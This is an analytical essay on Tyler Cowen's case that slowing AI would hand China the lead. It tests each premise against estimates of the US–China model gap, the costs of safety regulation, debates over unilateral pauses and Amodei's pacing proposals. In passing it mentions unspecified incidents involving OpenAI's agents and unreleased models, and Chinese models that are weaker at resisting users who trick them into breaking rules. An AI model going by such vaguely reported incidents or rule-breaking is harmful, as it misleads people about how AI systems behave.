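# Tyler Cowen's argument that slowing AI would help China

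## What Cowen argues, premise by premise

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since March 2023 that the United States should push ahead with artificial intelligence, in part because waiting would let China lead instead. He has made this argument on Marginal Revolution, the blog he writes with Alex Tabarrok, in Bloomberg opinion columns and, later, in the online magazine The Free Press. This reasoning is common in Washington, but Cowen's version is unusual because he combines it with the view that nobody can predict what AI will do in the long run, and the two are sometimes in tension.

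### The setting in March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, the most capable AI model at the time, in mid-March 2023. About two weeks later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and the historian Yuval Noah Harari signed it. Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, dated the letter to 29 March and noted that the companies concerned had barely responded, while commentators had said a great deal, much of it critical.

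The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the open letter's full text in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*. The signatories wanted a six-month pause that would be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and a government moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols. Other work on AI could continue.

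A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the pace at which frontier models improve, and a pause is its extreme form. A slowdown is unilateral when one company or country acts without waiting for others to agree. It is negotiated when the United States and China both accept it and each can check that the other is complying. As worded, the signatories' request was for something close to a negotiated slowdown, since "all key actors" would presumably include Chinese laboratories. But they never mentioned China or proposed a way to bring it in, and Cowen attacked the idea as a pause by American companies.

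Cowen was quick to oppose the letter calling for a six-month pause. Mowshowitz, who welcomed the letter, called him the "de facto opposition leader" and listed warnings about losing to China among the points in Cowen's first reply. Mowshowitz thought the pause would do OpenAI almost no harm, because the company could keep collecting data and refining GPT-4, then train a somewhat better successor six months later. He valued the pause mainly as practice in coordinating.

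### The essay of 27 March

Cowen set out his position two days before the letter appeared, in a Marginal Revolution post titled "Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history". The Free Press reprinted it that May as *There is no turning back on AI* (Cowen, 2023). The essay starts from two conditions that nearly every living American has known: American hegemony over much of the globe, with the physical safety it brought, and the absence of truly radical technological change. Cowen says people who grew up under those conditions have lived in a bubble "outside of history". He thinks AI is about to end the second condition and that the first is also under strain, depending on how Ukraine and Taiwan fare. He expects the good from the return of technological change to considerably outweigh the bad, but he does not extend that judgment to the loss of American hegemony, and this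 qualification matters for everything he then says about China.

Cowen's main comparison is to the printing press. He argues that the press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, and that although it also gave the world the writings of Lenin and Hitler and perhaps the Wars of Religion, anyone replaying history would take it "in a heartbeat". He also argues that no one in Gutenberg's time had any real idea of what was coming, and that the same was true at the start of the fossil fuel era. The second point weakens the first, because people who now judge printing favorably know how it turned out.

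Cowen's point about knowledge leads him to a position he calls radical agnosticism, which holds that nobody can predict AI's long-run effects and that every specific scenario is therefore unlikely. He applies this to existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently wreck its future. He calls that "a distant possibility", like every other future one might imagine. He also offers a psychological explanation for why clever people believe otherwise. He argues that destroying is easier than creating, so a story of destruction is easy to tell, whereas no one can spell out in advance how a changed society will function. The longer people argue from a blank slate, he thinks, the more pessimistic they become. He still favors work on alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, and has funded some of it through his grant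 program, Emergent Ventures.

Cowen then considers an obvious objection, that no one would board a plane under radical uncertainty about whether it could land. He answers that there is no "ongoing stasis" option, because the old stability is going to end anyway. The remaining question is whether Americans at least get something in return. He thinks they do, because AI would make intelligence more freely available and could help with other existential risks.

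Cowen argues that AI might extend American hegemony "just a bit more", which he considers critically important, and that Americans currently lead in AI. He sees no case for waiting and getting a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. He also sees no prospect of international cooperation, given that governments cannot revive the World Trade Organization, make the United Nations work or stop the war in Ukraine. Leaving China aside, he then asks what kind of civilization would lack the confidence to face more intelligence, and concludes that "we should take the plunge."

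Cowen does not explain the phrase "more Chinese", which can mean two different things. It could mean that Chinese developers would have to keep a powerful system under control and might do it worse than Americans would. In that case, the fear of China depends on alignment being a real and dangerous problem. It could also mean that they would succeed and the system would faithfully serve the aims of the Chinese state, in which case the fear depends on somebody having solved alignment.

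### The argument in five premises

Cowen writes as an essayist and numbers nothing. Put in order, the case against slowing down runs as follows:

1. Radical change is coming whatever the United States does.
2. If the United States slows down, China gains the lead.
3. No agreement with China is available.
4. A Chinese lead would be much worse than an American one.
5. The danger from AI itself is too uncertain to outweigh this.

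Therefore the United States should press ahead.

He states premises (1) and (3) outright. Under (1), however, he defends only the claim that the old stability is over, and a country that cannot avoid change may still have some control over its pace. For (3), he cites the three failures just mentioned. Two are organizations with well over a hundred members and the third is a war, so none closely resembles a bargain between two powers over one technology.

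Cowen states only part of premise (5). He says explicitly that the danger is remote and that no one can foresee it. He leaves the reader to accept that such an uncertain danger should count for less than a Chinese lead, even though the consequences of that lead also have to be predicted over the long run.

The biggest gap is in premise (2). Cowen asks whether Americans should "wait", and assumes that waiting would give China the advantage. He gives no figure for the length of the wait or for the lead, which is how far one country's best models are ahead of the other's, usually measured in months. The effect of a six-month pause would depend on whether the lead was three months or two years. He also doesn't discuss what keeps a follower behind or lets it catch up. That depends heavily on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, and therefore on export controls, the American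 limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. It also depends heavily on distillation, which lets a follower catch up cheaply by training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Premise (2) also relies on an unstated assumption. For the conclusion to follow, slowing down must lose the lead, and pressing ahead must keep it. If followers can copy quickly enough, moving faster protects the lead less than it seems to. Early in 2023, Cowen told Schneider in *Tyler Cowen on AI and China*, an interview for the newsletter ChinaTalk, that AI was spreading very quickly and was much easier to copy than he would have thought even a year before. He was talking about the balance between individuals and large institutions, and did not apply the observation to countries.

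Cowen only partly states premise (4). He says that extending American hegemony matters a great deal, and he implies that the answer to his question about a "more Chinese" alignment problem is no. He does not say why a Chinese lead would be worse, or by how much. The size of the harm depends partly on whether the leader merely sells better products for a while or gains a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Cowen's feelings about American dominance were also more mixed than the essay suggests. In the interview with Schneider, he called the United States "by far, number one" in AI and thought this might assure another American century. He then said that although he was patriotic, he found the prospect worrying and not entirely healthy.

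China takes up very little of the essay. The word "China" never occurs in it, "Chinese" occurs once, and the case about hegemony, waiting and cooperation takes four sentences in one paragraph. Without them, Cowen would still recommend the plunge because of AI's benefits, the impossibility of standing still and his distrust of forecasts. Refuting premise (2) or (4) would therefore remove one of his main reasons but leave others. Even so, some readers began discussing the race with China at once. In *AI Race*, a guest article for ChinaTalk, Prasad and Welch opened with Cowen's phrase about living outside of history, then discussed the pause letter and argued that the United States has to compete.

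### How the China premise recurs

Cowen's later columns vary in how much they rely on China, and in the one that deals most directly with the safety debate, he mentions it in only one sentence. Bloomberg published that column on 20 November 2023, just after OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Advisor Perspectives carried the full text. Cowen argues there that AI is no more dangerous than supervolcanoes, asteroids or nuclear war, and that it would have been a mistake to press even a "slow down" button on printing or electricity. He expects AI to lower existential risk on balance because better science helps against the other dangers. He also cites market evidence that risk premiums were not especially high, and says the pessimists he questioned had almost never changed their investments to match their beliefs. In the sentence on China, he writes that if it or another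 hostile power reached super-powerful AI first, that would be a further risk, "not quite existential but worth avoiding, especially for Americans."

That is a modest description of the harm in premise (4). It implies that a Chinese lead would be less bad than the catastrophe that advocates of a pause fear. The comparison therefore supports Cowen only if he is right that the catastrophe is very improbable, or that AI reduces such risks overall, so his argument depends mostly on premise (5).

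Earlier that year, Cowen had relied more on national rivalry. On 3 April, Cowen (2023) responded to the pause letter in *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves*, warning that a slowdown would politicize AI, damage American national security and possibly drain talent from leading companies. He also feared that once politicians got involved, they could extend the delay indefinitely. The following month Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google and spoke publicly about the dangers of AI. Cowen replied in a column that the Star Tribune printed, in which he stated his own prior beliefs. One was that national rivalries will always exist, "thus the need to outrace China". The others were that decentralized societies are robust, that the world has come through technological upheavals before, and that intellectuals talk themselves into doom too easily. He acknowledged that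 the dispute was largely about such priors and was much less rigorous than, say, economists' debates over the minimum wage. The need to outrace China is therefore one of his starting assumptions, and he offers no evidence for it in the column.

In *New laws to regulate AI would be premature*, which reports his remarks to a Senate forum in late October, Cowen opposed any general regulation or licensing of AI for the time being. He said Congress might consider it once the industry had settled, the risks were better known and it was clear whether American firms had kept their leads over China's. He again cited the printing press as a technology that no one should have had to prove harmless in advance. Although he was intent on the United States staying ahead, he allowed that it might never match China in assembling raw computing power. He wanted it to compete by admitting more skilled immigrants,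 speeding up science funding and cutting the permits that hold up chip factories.

Cowen first gave a reason for premise (4) in a May 2024 Bloomberg column, which declared that the AI safety movement had died that month. In the version reprinted as The Irish Times' *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024), he wrote that lawmakers seemed to understand that they would rather face the risks of American AI than those of Chinese AI with no American counterweight. He said they had learned this from the early history of Covid, when the Chinese government "behaved recklessly and nontransparently". He excerpted the same passage on his blog, in Marginal Revolution's *The death of the AI safety movement?* (2024). The passage supports the first reading of "more Chinese", where the worry is that something dangerous will be handled carelessly, more than it supports the second. He bases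 his closing advice to "forge ahead" on a different argument, that engineers never made computers or the printing press safe beforehand and people dealt with the problems case by case.

Cowen does not argue from the history of technology alone in any of these columns, though he came close in November 2023. In an April 2025 interview, according to TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2025), he described China's reliance on American models as a form of soft power for the United States. He discussed AI again in a long interview in February 2026. In March, according to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), he argued that nationalizing or slowing AI would cause the United States to lose the race.

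In August 2026, Cowen wrote in The Free Press that "not much" could stop or significantly slow the advance of AI. Economic and political circumstances would affect the exact speed, he argued, but the pace would depend more on the logic of the technology than on anything else. He pointed out that Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the dot-com crash, and that builders kept building homes after the housing crash. Similarly, one or more AI companies might go bankrupt, but the foundation for their models would remain. He was untroubled even by the news that Situational Awareness, a hedge fund invested in AI, had lost $35 billion within two weeks in July.

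This claim is about whether a slowdown is feasible and does not settle whether it would be desirable. Crashes are also accidents, so their history is little evidence of what two governments could do on purpose. If the claim also holds for governments, it strengthens premise (1) but weakens the rest of the argument, because a United States that cannot slow AI down does not need a warning about what China would do during a US slowdown. In April 2023 Cowen had opposed a pause partly because he feared it might never end.

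## Whether slowing down would give China the lead

Cowen's second premise depends on how far ahead the United States is and how quickly China would catch up if American companies slowed down. His third premise, that no agreement with China is available, matters more the longer a slowdown would have to last.

### The size of the lead in late 2026

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, combines many test results into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. American developers built every model at the frontier of this index from 2023 to December 2025. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

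The most useful evidence for late 2026 is a single model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese laboratory Moonshot released on 23 October. In a reply to *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, a commenter reported that it scored 162 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was the first model to exceed that score, on 23 April, which puts Moonshot six months behind. Abu Baker had cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, as evidence that the gap was wider than one to three months, and concluded that American companies could stop for a month without risking the lead.

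Other observers gave similar estimates of the US lead. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told a Harvard audience in October that it was about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, put it at six to nine months in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*. Cowen has put China about a year behind.

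Some evidence points to a narrower gap. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. This compares types of release, not countries, but the best open-weight model in July was probably Chinese, an earlier version of Kimi, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Stanford University's AI Index put the performance gap at only 2.7%, which The Next Web (2026) reported as China having nearly closed it. That percentage can't be converted into months, because the last few points near the top of a test can take longer to gain than all the earlier ones.

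The true gap may also be wider than any of these figures, because they all compare released models. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Simon Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes incidents involving "powerful, unreleased AI models" inside American companies. Chinese laboratories may be holding models back too, and outsiders can't measure how capable either side's unreleased models are. Six months is a reasonable working figure for the gap between released models.

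### What safety rules would cost

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten in November 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander tried to calculate how much safety regulation would reduce America's lead. He started with compute, of which the United States had about ten times as much as China, and took this to be worth a lead of one to two years. He argued that the advantage in chips carries over to models because a model's quality depends mainly on the compute used to train it.

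He then estimated the cost of the rules that legislators were actually discussing: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball. These would require the largest developers to publish their safety policies and the documents that set out what their models are allowed to do, and would bar them from punishing whistleblowers. Developers would also have to test whether a model could help someone attack infrastructure or build a biological weapon, and tell the government if it could.

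Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already ran tests of this kind on budgets that Alexander estimated at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a large company doing the same work, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more he expected GPT-6 to cost. People at AI laboratories told him that complexity and delay would make the real cost about ten times higher, or 1% of training costs. He added another 1% for outside audits and chips that report their location, which he expected to be demanded next. If the United States could otherwise train a model ten times bigger than China's best, it could still train one about 9.8 times bigger after spending this 2%.

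A 2% cost would shorten the American lead by three to six days, using Alexander's conversion of compute into time and assuming that each doubling of compute adds the same number of months. If he had underestimated the cost by a factor of ten, the loss would be five to ten weeks. He thinks chip policy matters far more. He cites Institute for Progress projections that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if smuggling stopped, ten times as much if it continued, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips to China. Some safety rules might lengthen the lead. SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle.

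This is a good answer to Cowen's advice to the Senate forum, as far as that advice rested on protecting the American lead. Disclosure, testing, audits and chip tracking cost too little to decide who leads. But the calculation covers only those rules. Alexander excludes laws on how businesses use AI, such as Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination, and thinks they could do real harm because China's best chance lies in applications. He also leaves out a long unilateral pause, because he says most people who want a pause want a mutual one. Such a pause needs a separate calculation, since a country that has stopped training frontier models gets no benefit from being able to train bigger ones.

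### How much of China's progress depends on America's

The American lead over China is shorter than the difference in compute would suggest. Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China, which by Alexander's conversion should give it a lead of ten to twenty months. Epoch and others observe a lead of six to nine months. The conversion is rough, but Chinese laboratories are probably benefiting from something other than compute. Alexander wrote that most advances by one country spread quickly to the other or are stolen.

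Distillation is one likely way for Chinese developers to catch up. In July 2026, the American developer Anthropic complained that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap by distilling models without permission (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic was asking for tighter export controls at the time and has a commercial interest in the claim, which may still be true.

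If Chinese AI progress depends partly on American AI, a US slowdown would also slow China. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a LessWrong post, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that people should ask what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a part that comes from domestic compute, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States. The American part includes distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage and the help that Chinese researchers get from using American models. They single out distillation because it probably has a large influence and is relatively easy to reduce.

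A simple illustration shows how much this could matter. Suppose the lead is L months and the United States halts frontier development for T months. Suppose also that a share d of Chinese progress depends on new American models and stops when they stop. China then gains (1 − d) months of ground for every month of the halt, and the remaining lead is

L − (1 − d)T.

If the lead is six months, a six-month halt would eliminate it if d is zero and leave three months if d is 0.5. At a d of 0.5, the lead would run out after a year. It would survive a three-year halt only if d were above five-sixths.

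Nobody has a good estimate of d, and it would probably change over time. A laboratory six months behind could keep distilling existing American models for some time after new ones stopped appearing, so a halt would slow it less in the early months than in the later ones. Smuggled chips would also keep working. But distillation is much better for catching up than for overtaking, and a Chinese laboratory that caught up would have to do the expensive part of the research itself.

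Cowen's second premise is therefore too general. It is false for a pause of a month or two and very likely true for a halt of several years. Whether it is true for the six months that the 2023 open letter requested depends on d.

### Whether to stop alone

In the autumn of 2026, people who take the danger from AI seriously argued over whether a company or country should stop without waiting for others. Alexander started the argument with his essay "Against SURA". SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", is his label for the view that careful companies should stop, their employees should quit and countries should restrict AI, whatever their rivals do.

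Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarized Alexander's reasoning. Alexander divides plans into Plan A, a global pause, and Plan C, everything else. He thinks Plan A is better but probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance of survival depends on doing Plan C well. That requires people who care about alignment to work inside the leading companies. Telling them all to leave would risk that chance for a pause that may never happen.

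This resembles Cowen's argument about China, with careless companies in place of the Chinese government. The main difference is that Cowen thinks catastrophe is very unlikely, while Alexander is frightened by the race and is trying to find the least dangerous way through it.

Mowshowitz accepted that a global pause probably won't happen and called this Alexander's strongest point. He still expected reasonable forms of unilateral stopping to help on balance, even if the race continued. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to the fallback plan, Plan C, under which the good companies go as fast as they can so that they have time for safety work before the others catch up. He argued that in practice this amounts to the same thing as the openly nationalistic case for racing. Alexander replied, in a passage quoted in Pace's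 *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), that his first choice remained a mutual pause that included governments, and his second a pause among the most safety-minded companies.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thought that Alexander had argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving 2026) describes a better version, in which one leading company pauses but resumes training if nobody follows. The company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller experiments on capabilities too, and moves its staff to alignment and product work. It defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else, and offers to strengthen that definition with other companies and countries over time.

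A pause of this kind limits what the company can lose. If it waited three months for a response and got none, a rival could gain at most about three months on it. Irving concedes, however, that the company has to decide whether others are really following, and that the evidence will be ambiguous. Companies do not usually act on ambiguous evidence, so persuading one to pause conditionally may be no easier than persuading it to pause unconditionally.

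Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes something similar for a whole country in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland 2026). The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate hard. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. Lifland believes that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. He accepts that the American lead is much shorter than that, and concludes that an agreement with China is probably necessary. On this view, Cowen is right that a long slowdown by the United States alone would give China the lead, and the remaining dispute is about Cowen's third premise.

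### Whether China would agree

Cowen dismissed international cooperation in 2023 by pointing to the World Trade Organization, the United Nations and the war in Ukraine. Alexander argues for cooperation in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue published on Astral Codex Ten in March 2026. One speaker keeps proposing a mutual pause, while the other keeps attacking a unilateral one. Under the proposal, each government would monitor the other's data centers, which Alexander thinks would be less intrusive than nuclear inspection has been. The two countries would agree in advance on what should trigger and end a pause. Training of new models would slow or stop, but people could keep using existing ones.

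Alexander gives some reasons why China might be open to a pause. It is behind, so it has more to gain from one. Chinese scientists have had fairly successful low-level discussions with outsiders, and Xi Jinping has expressed some concern about AI risk. Alexander admits it is not obvious that China would agree, and wants at least a framework that both governments could use after a frightening accident. Cowen considered cooperation before rejecting it, so his position is not quite the same as that of the opponent in the dialogue.

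Goldstein and Salib argue on the legal site Lawfare that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so Washington must be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual one. This is a serious problem for Alexander's first reason. A country that is behind gains from a pause if it expects to catch up during or after it, but a pause that keeps it behind is much less attractive. China would need to be offered something besides safety, or be penalized for refusing.

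In September 2026 the chief executive of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, put the question to a practical test. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for developers to slow the rate at which they improve AI, citing the growing part that AI plays in building its successors and a recent incident with OpenAI's agents. He thought that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. He proposed three steps:

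- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

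Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead, but he also hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for alignment work. With a lead of about six months, it would be hard to do both unless China also slowed down, whether by agreement, because of tighter chip controls, or because it had fewer new models to distill.

Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, both responded favorably. In his 2023 column against the pause letter, Cowen had assumed that a slowdown would be imposed on the leading companies, but now the heads of three of them were asking for one. Karpf agreed that the race was dangerous, but he noted that Anthropic was winning it and did not think the industry should police itself.

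President Trump responded that week with a series of social media posts about winning. Leavy (2026) sided with him in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) takes the opposite view, provided that Washington makes a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint in return. Leavy's criticism applies most strongly to Amodei's second step, in which only democratic countries take part, and much less to the third.

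The two governments had an opportunity to discuss pacing at their upcoming talks on AI. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged them to do so, beginning with a shared way to define urgent safety concerns and an exchange of research. China's commerce ministry rejected Amodei's proposal. That is discouraging but weak evidence of what Beijing would accept from Washington, since the proposal came from a company that had spent the summer lobbying for tighter export controls on China. Trump and Xi met later in the month.

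By the end of November, advocates of a slowdown still described an agreement with China as something they had yet to secure, and Amodei was concentrating on American law. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation, including a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a much more capable model to help build the next. Lifland estimated that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Chinese laboratories kept their pace, the second delay would use up most of a six-month lead. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day waiting period would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. Amodei still opposed an outright pause, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful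 AI first.

On 6 December he wrote that the United States should pause only as part of a global move that included China. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reported that he put the chances of China joining at "very low", "but we should try". That forecast is close to Cowen's third premise. Cowen's conclusion does not follow from it, because American laboratories can keep working while diplomats talk, and the United States would keep its lead if China refused the offer.

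## How dangerous a Chinese lead would be

Even if a long slowdown would put China ahead, that is a reason to avoid one only if a Chinese lead would do serious harm. For years Cowen said little about that harm beyond pointing to Beijing's conduct early in the Covid pandemic. He gave a much fuller account in February 2026, when Jake Sullivan and Jon Finer, Sullivan's deputy in the Biden White House, interviewed him for their podcast, The Long Game. In the transcript, *AI With a Western Soul* (2026), he describes China as a rival with limited aims and doubts that a lead in AI is worth as much as many strategists suppose. Both views make his fourth premise harder to defend.

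### What China wants

Cowen thinks China badly wants Taiwan, wants most of Asia to defer to it, and wants the United States out of the region, though Beijing may think it unrealistic to get the Americans out of Japan. In his view, China will take whatever gains it can get elsewhere, but it does not expect to dominate the Americas or win over Western Europe. He would bet against a war between the great powers. He was much less sure that the United States could avoid being pushed out of most of Asia, and he called that outcome "a much worse world than what we have right now."

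He also expects success to make China more cautious. In the medium term, he thinks, the United States and China may work together against terrorist groups and troublesome smaller states, much as the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated during the Second World War. On this view, the main harm from a Chinese lead would be the loss of America's position in Asia. That would be serious, especially for Taiwan, but far less serious than Chinese domination of the world.

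Cowen acknowledged that he could be wrong, because "China will always surprise us." He gave a 10% chance to one possible surprise, that China turns away from AI. He thinks the Communist Party feels threatened by the prospect of no longer being the smartest entity in the country.

Some evidence suggests that the Party is nervous about AI. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes a September essay by the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, who worried mainly that deepfakes and influence operations could undermine social stability. But Chen was writing about people misusing AI, which a government can try to police while promoting the technology everywhere else. In an interview with Derek Thompson (*How China Thinks About AI*, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says that AI is by far the technology China's leaders care about most. Ten percent therefore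 looks high.

If China does continue on its current path, Cowen expects its models to remain about a year behind, a somewhat longer lag than most measurements show. But he thinks its energy advantage could still put it ahead in practice. Kyle Chan's testimony to a House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), reported that China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025 and had built the equivalent of the entire American power grid in four years. If energy matters more than model quality, pressing ahead with frontier training will not keep the United States in front.

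### Western values in Chinese models

Cowen's most unusual claim about China is that its models think like Westerners. Most of the good text on the internet and in books comes from the West, he argues, so models trained on it pick up Western habits of reasoning, and it is hard to make them very different "without making them much stupider." He made this argument earlier in a column excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Will American soft power triumph through AI?* (2025), adding that DeepSeek, then the leading Chinese model, was very probably distilled from OpenAI's models. He made an exception for questions that openly challenge the Communist Party, such as some about Taiwan. Otherwise he expected Chinese companies, officials and eventually the Party itself to think more like Westerners as they came to rely on these systems.

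Even if he is right, Western training data would do little to keep Chinese developers from losing control of a powerful system, which is one danger in a "more Chinese" alignment problem. American developers train on much the same text and still have an alignment problem. Chinese developers may also take less care. Chan told the committee that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, among others, had found Chinese models weaker in basic safety features, such as resistance to users who try to trick them into breaking their rules. According to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, another of Thompson's interviewees, Chinese laboratories hope to piggyback on American alignment work.

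The other danger is that the developers keep control and the state uses the system for its own ends. The model's values do even less to limit that. A model that argues like an American professor can still sort surveillance footage, find flaws in a foreign power grid or steer a drone, because none of those tasks depends on its opinions. Its values would protect people only if it refused the work, and a developer that had solved alignment could train it not to refuse. Chinese developers already control what their models will discuss. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* describes the censorship built into DeepSeek's models. The Party cares most about political topics, which Cowen treats as a minor exception.

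His argument is stronger on culture, where it works against premise (4). If Chinese models carry Western ideas, their spread abroad does less cultural harm than Americans might fear. They are spreading quickly. Chan noted that downloads of Chinese models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, had overtaken those of American ones. China may still gain influence as the supplier. Noema's *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power* includes the argument that Washington helped China gain influence by temporarily cutting off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5, which gave other governments a reason to prefer models that nobody can take away.

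### What a lead would buy

Many people in Washington fear something much worse than lost influence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how, after the release of ChatGPT, Biden administration officials came to believe that human-level AI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that it could give a country a decisive strategic advantage. Scott Bessent, Trump's Treasury secretary, holds a strong version of this last idea. By Sheehan's summary, Bessent thinks a China with superintelligence could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the country permanently subservient. Sheehan adds that nuclear security specialists find this very hard to believe.

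Cowen does not believe the theory either. When Sullivan, who is also a skeptic, put it to him, he denied that AI would ever improve itself at enormous speed without people steering it and putting it to use. He also argued that even a large lead would not achieve much. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb was a big advantage, but it lasted only a few years. A comparable lead in AI might give the United States two or three years of confidence that it could defend Taiwan. He said Americans tend not to act on such temporary advantages, recalling that in the 1950s they had plans to bomb China before it could build nuclear weapons but never carried them out. Once China caught up, the two countries would be back where they started, "but at a higher level of destructiveness."

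Sullivan pointed out that believers in the theory can answer that the leader could sabotage everyone else's training runs while it is ahead. Cowen replied that China would only have to disconnect some of its work from global networks. Chinese laboratories use those networks to learn from American models, so disconnecting would make that harder, but it would probably be enough to keep some training going.

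Cowen's case is weakest where he denies rapid self-improvement by AI. By September, Amodei was citing AI's growing role in building its successors as a reason to slow down. The rest of the case does not depend on that denial, because Cowen concedes to his opponents that a large lead is possible and then asks what the United States would do with one.

His doubts also fit his view that AI will change the economy slowly. Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, guessed that AI would add half a percentage point a year to economic growth. Much of the economy, such as government and universities, adopts new tools slowly. Speeding up one step in a process also makes the next step the bottleneck. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, companies would still have to wait for regulators to approve the drugs. And when people and machines work together, the weakest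 member limits the result, and that will increasingly be the human. He told Sullivan and Finer that AI would make the world very different within ten to fifteen years, but not within five.

If AI adds half a percentage point a year to growth, a lead is worth little economically. A country that got the same boost three years late would have an economy about 1.5% smaller than if it had got it on time. A lead in military uses could matter more. Cowen makes an exception for specialized calculations that a machine can do without human colleagues. Searching an enemy's software for flaws may be one of them, and a lead in that could matter long before it showed up in growth figures.

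He supported export controls when the government introduced them and would keep them now, but he expects their value to decline and China to catch up. "But limited gains are better than no gains," he said. Chan's testimony supports him on both points. The controls have slowed Chinese laboratories by limiting their compute, but they have also pushed China to build its own chip industry. Nvidia held at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but in 2025 domestic chips made up nearly 41%.

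### If a lead is worth little

If an American lead gives Washington two or three years that it would not use, and China will catch up anyway, it is hard to see why losing the lead would be a disaster, which is a problem for Cowen's argument. He even pointed out that China might cure cancer if it led, which would be wonderful for many Americans.

Cowen still thought the lead mattered, and said in the same answer that he would be "extremely uncomfortable" in a world where China had the AI edge. The best defense of that position is that an American lead and a Chinese lead need not be equally important. Let A be what the United States gains from being ahead rather than level, and B what it loses from being behind rather than level. If it goes from ahead to behind, it loses A + B. Cowen's argument about unused windows suggests that A is small, but it is much weaker evidence about B because it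 rests on American habits. China wants to change who governs Taiwan, and a government with that kind of aim has more use for a window of advantage than one that is mostly satisfied with existing borders.

Cowen did not spell out this reply, and it has limits. Nuclear weapons would restrain China if it took the lead, as they restrain the United States now. The United States would also start catching up at once, with far more compute than China has had while behind. And an American lead in AI might not save Taiwan. Cowen expects China to move against the island in some way, perhaps by blockade, and guesses that the United States is not prepared to go to war over it.

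The difference between A and B also affects how long a slowdown could safely last. A pause that only used up the lead, as a six-month pause might if the lead were six months, would leave the two countries level. The immediate loss would be only A, the part Cowen thinks is small. China could then pull ahead more easily, so some of B should be counted too. Still, premise (4) counts mainly against slowdowns long enough to put China clearly in front.

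Cowen says that even limited gains count, but they have to be weighed against the downsides. A Lawfare article argues, about regulation in general, that American superiority in AI helps at the margin but does not justify giving up the cost-benefit analysis applied to other technologies.
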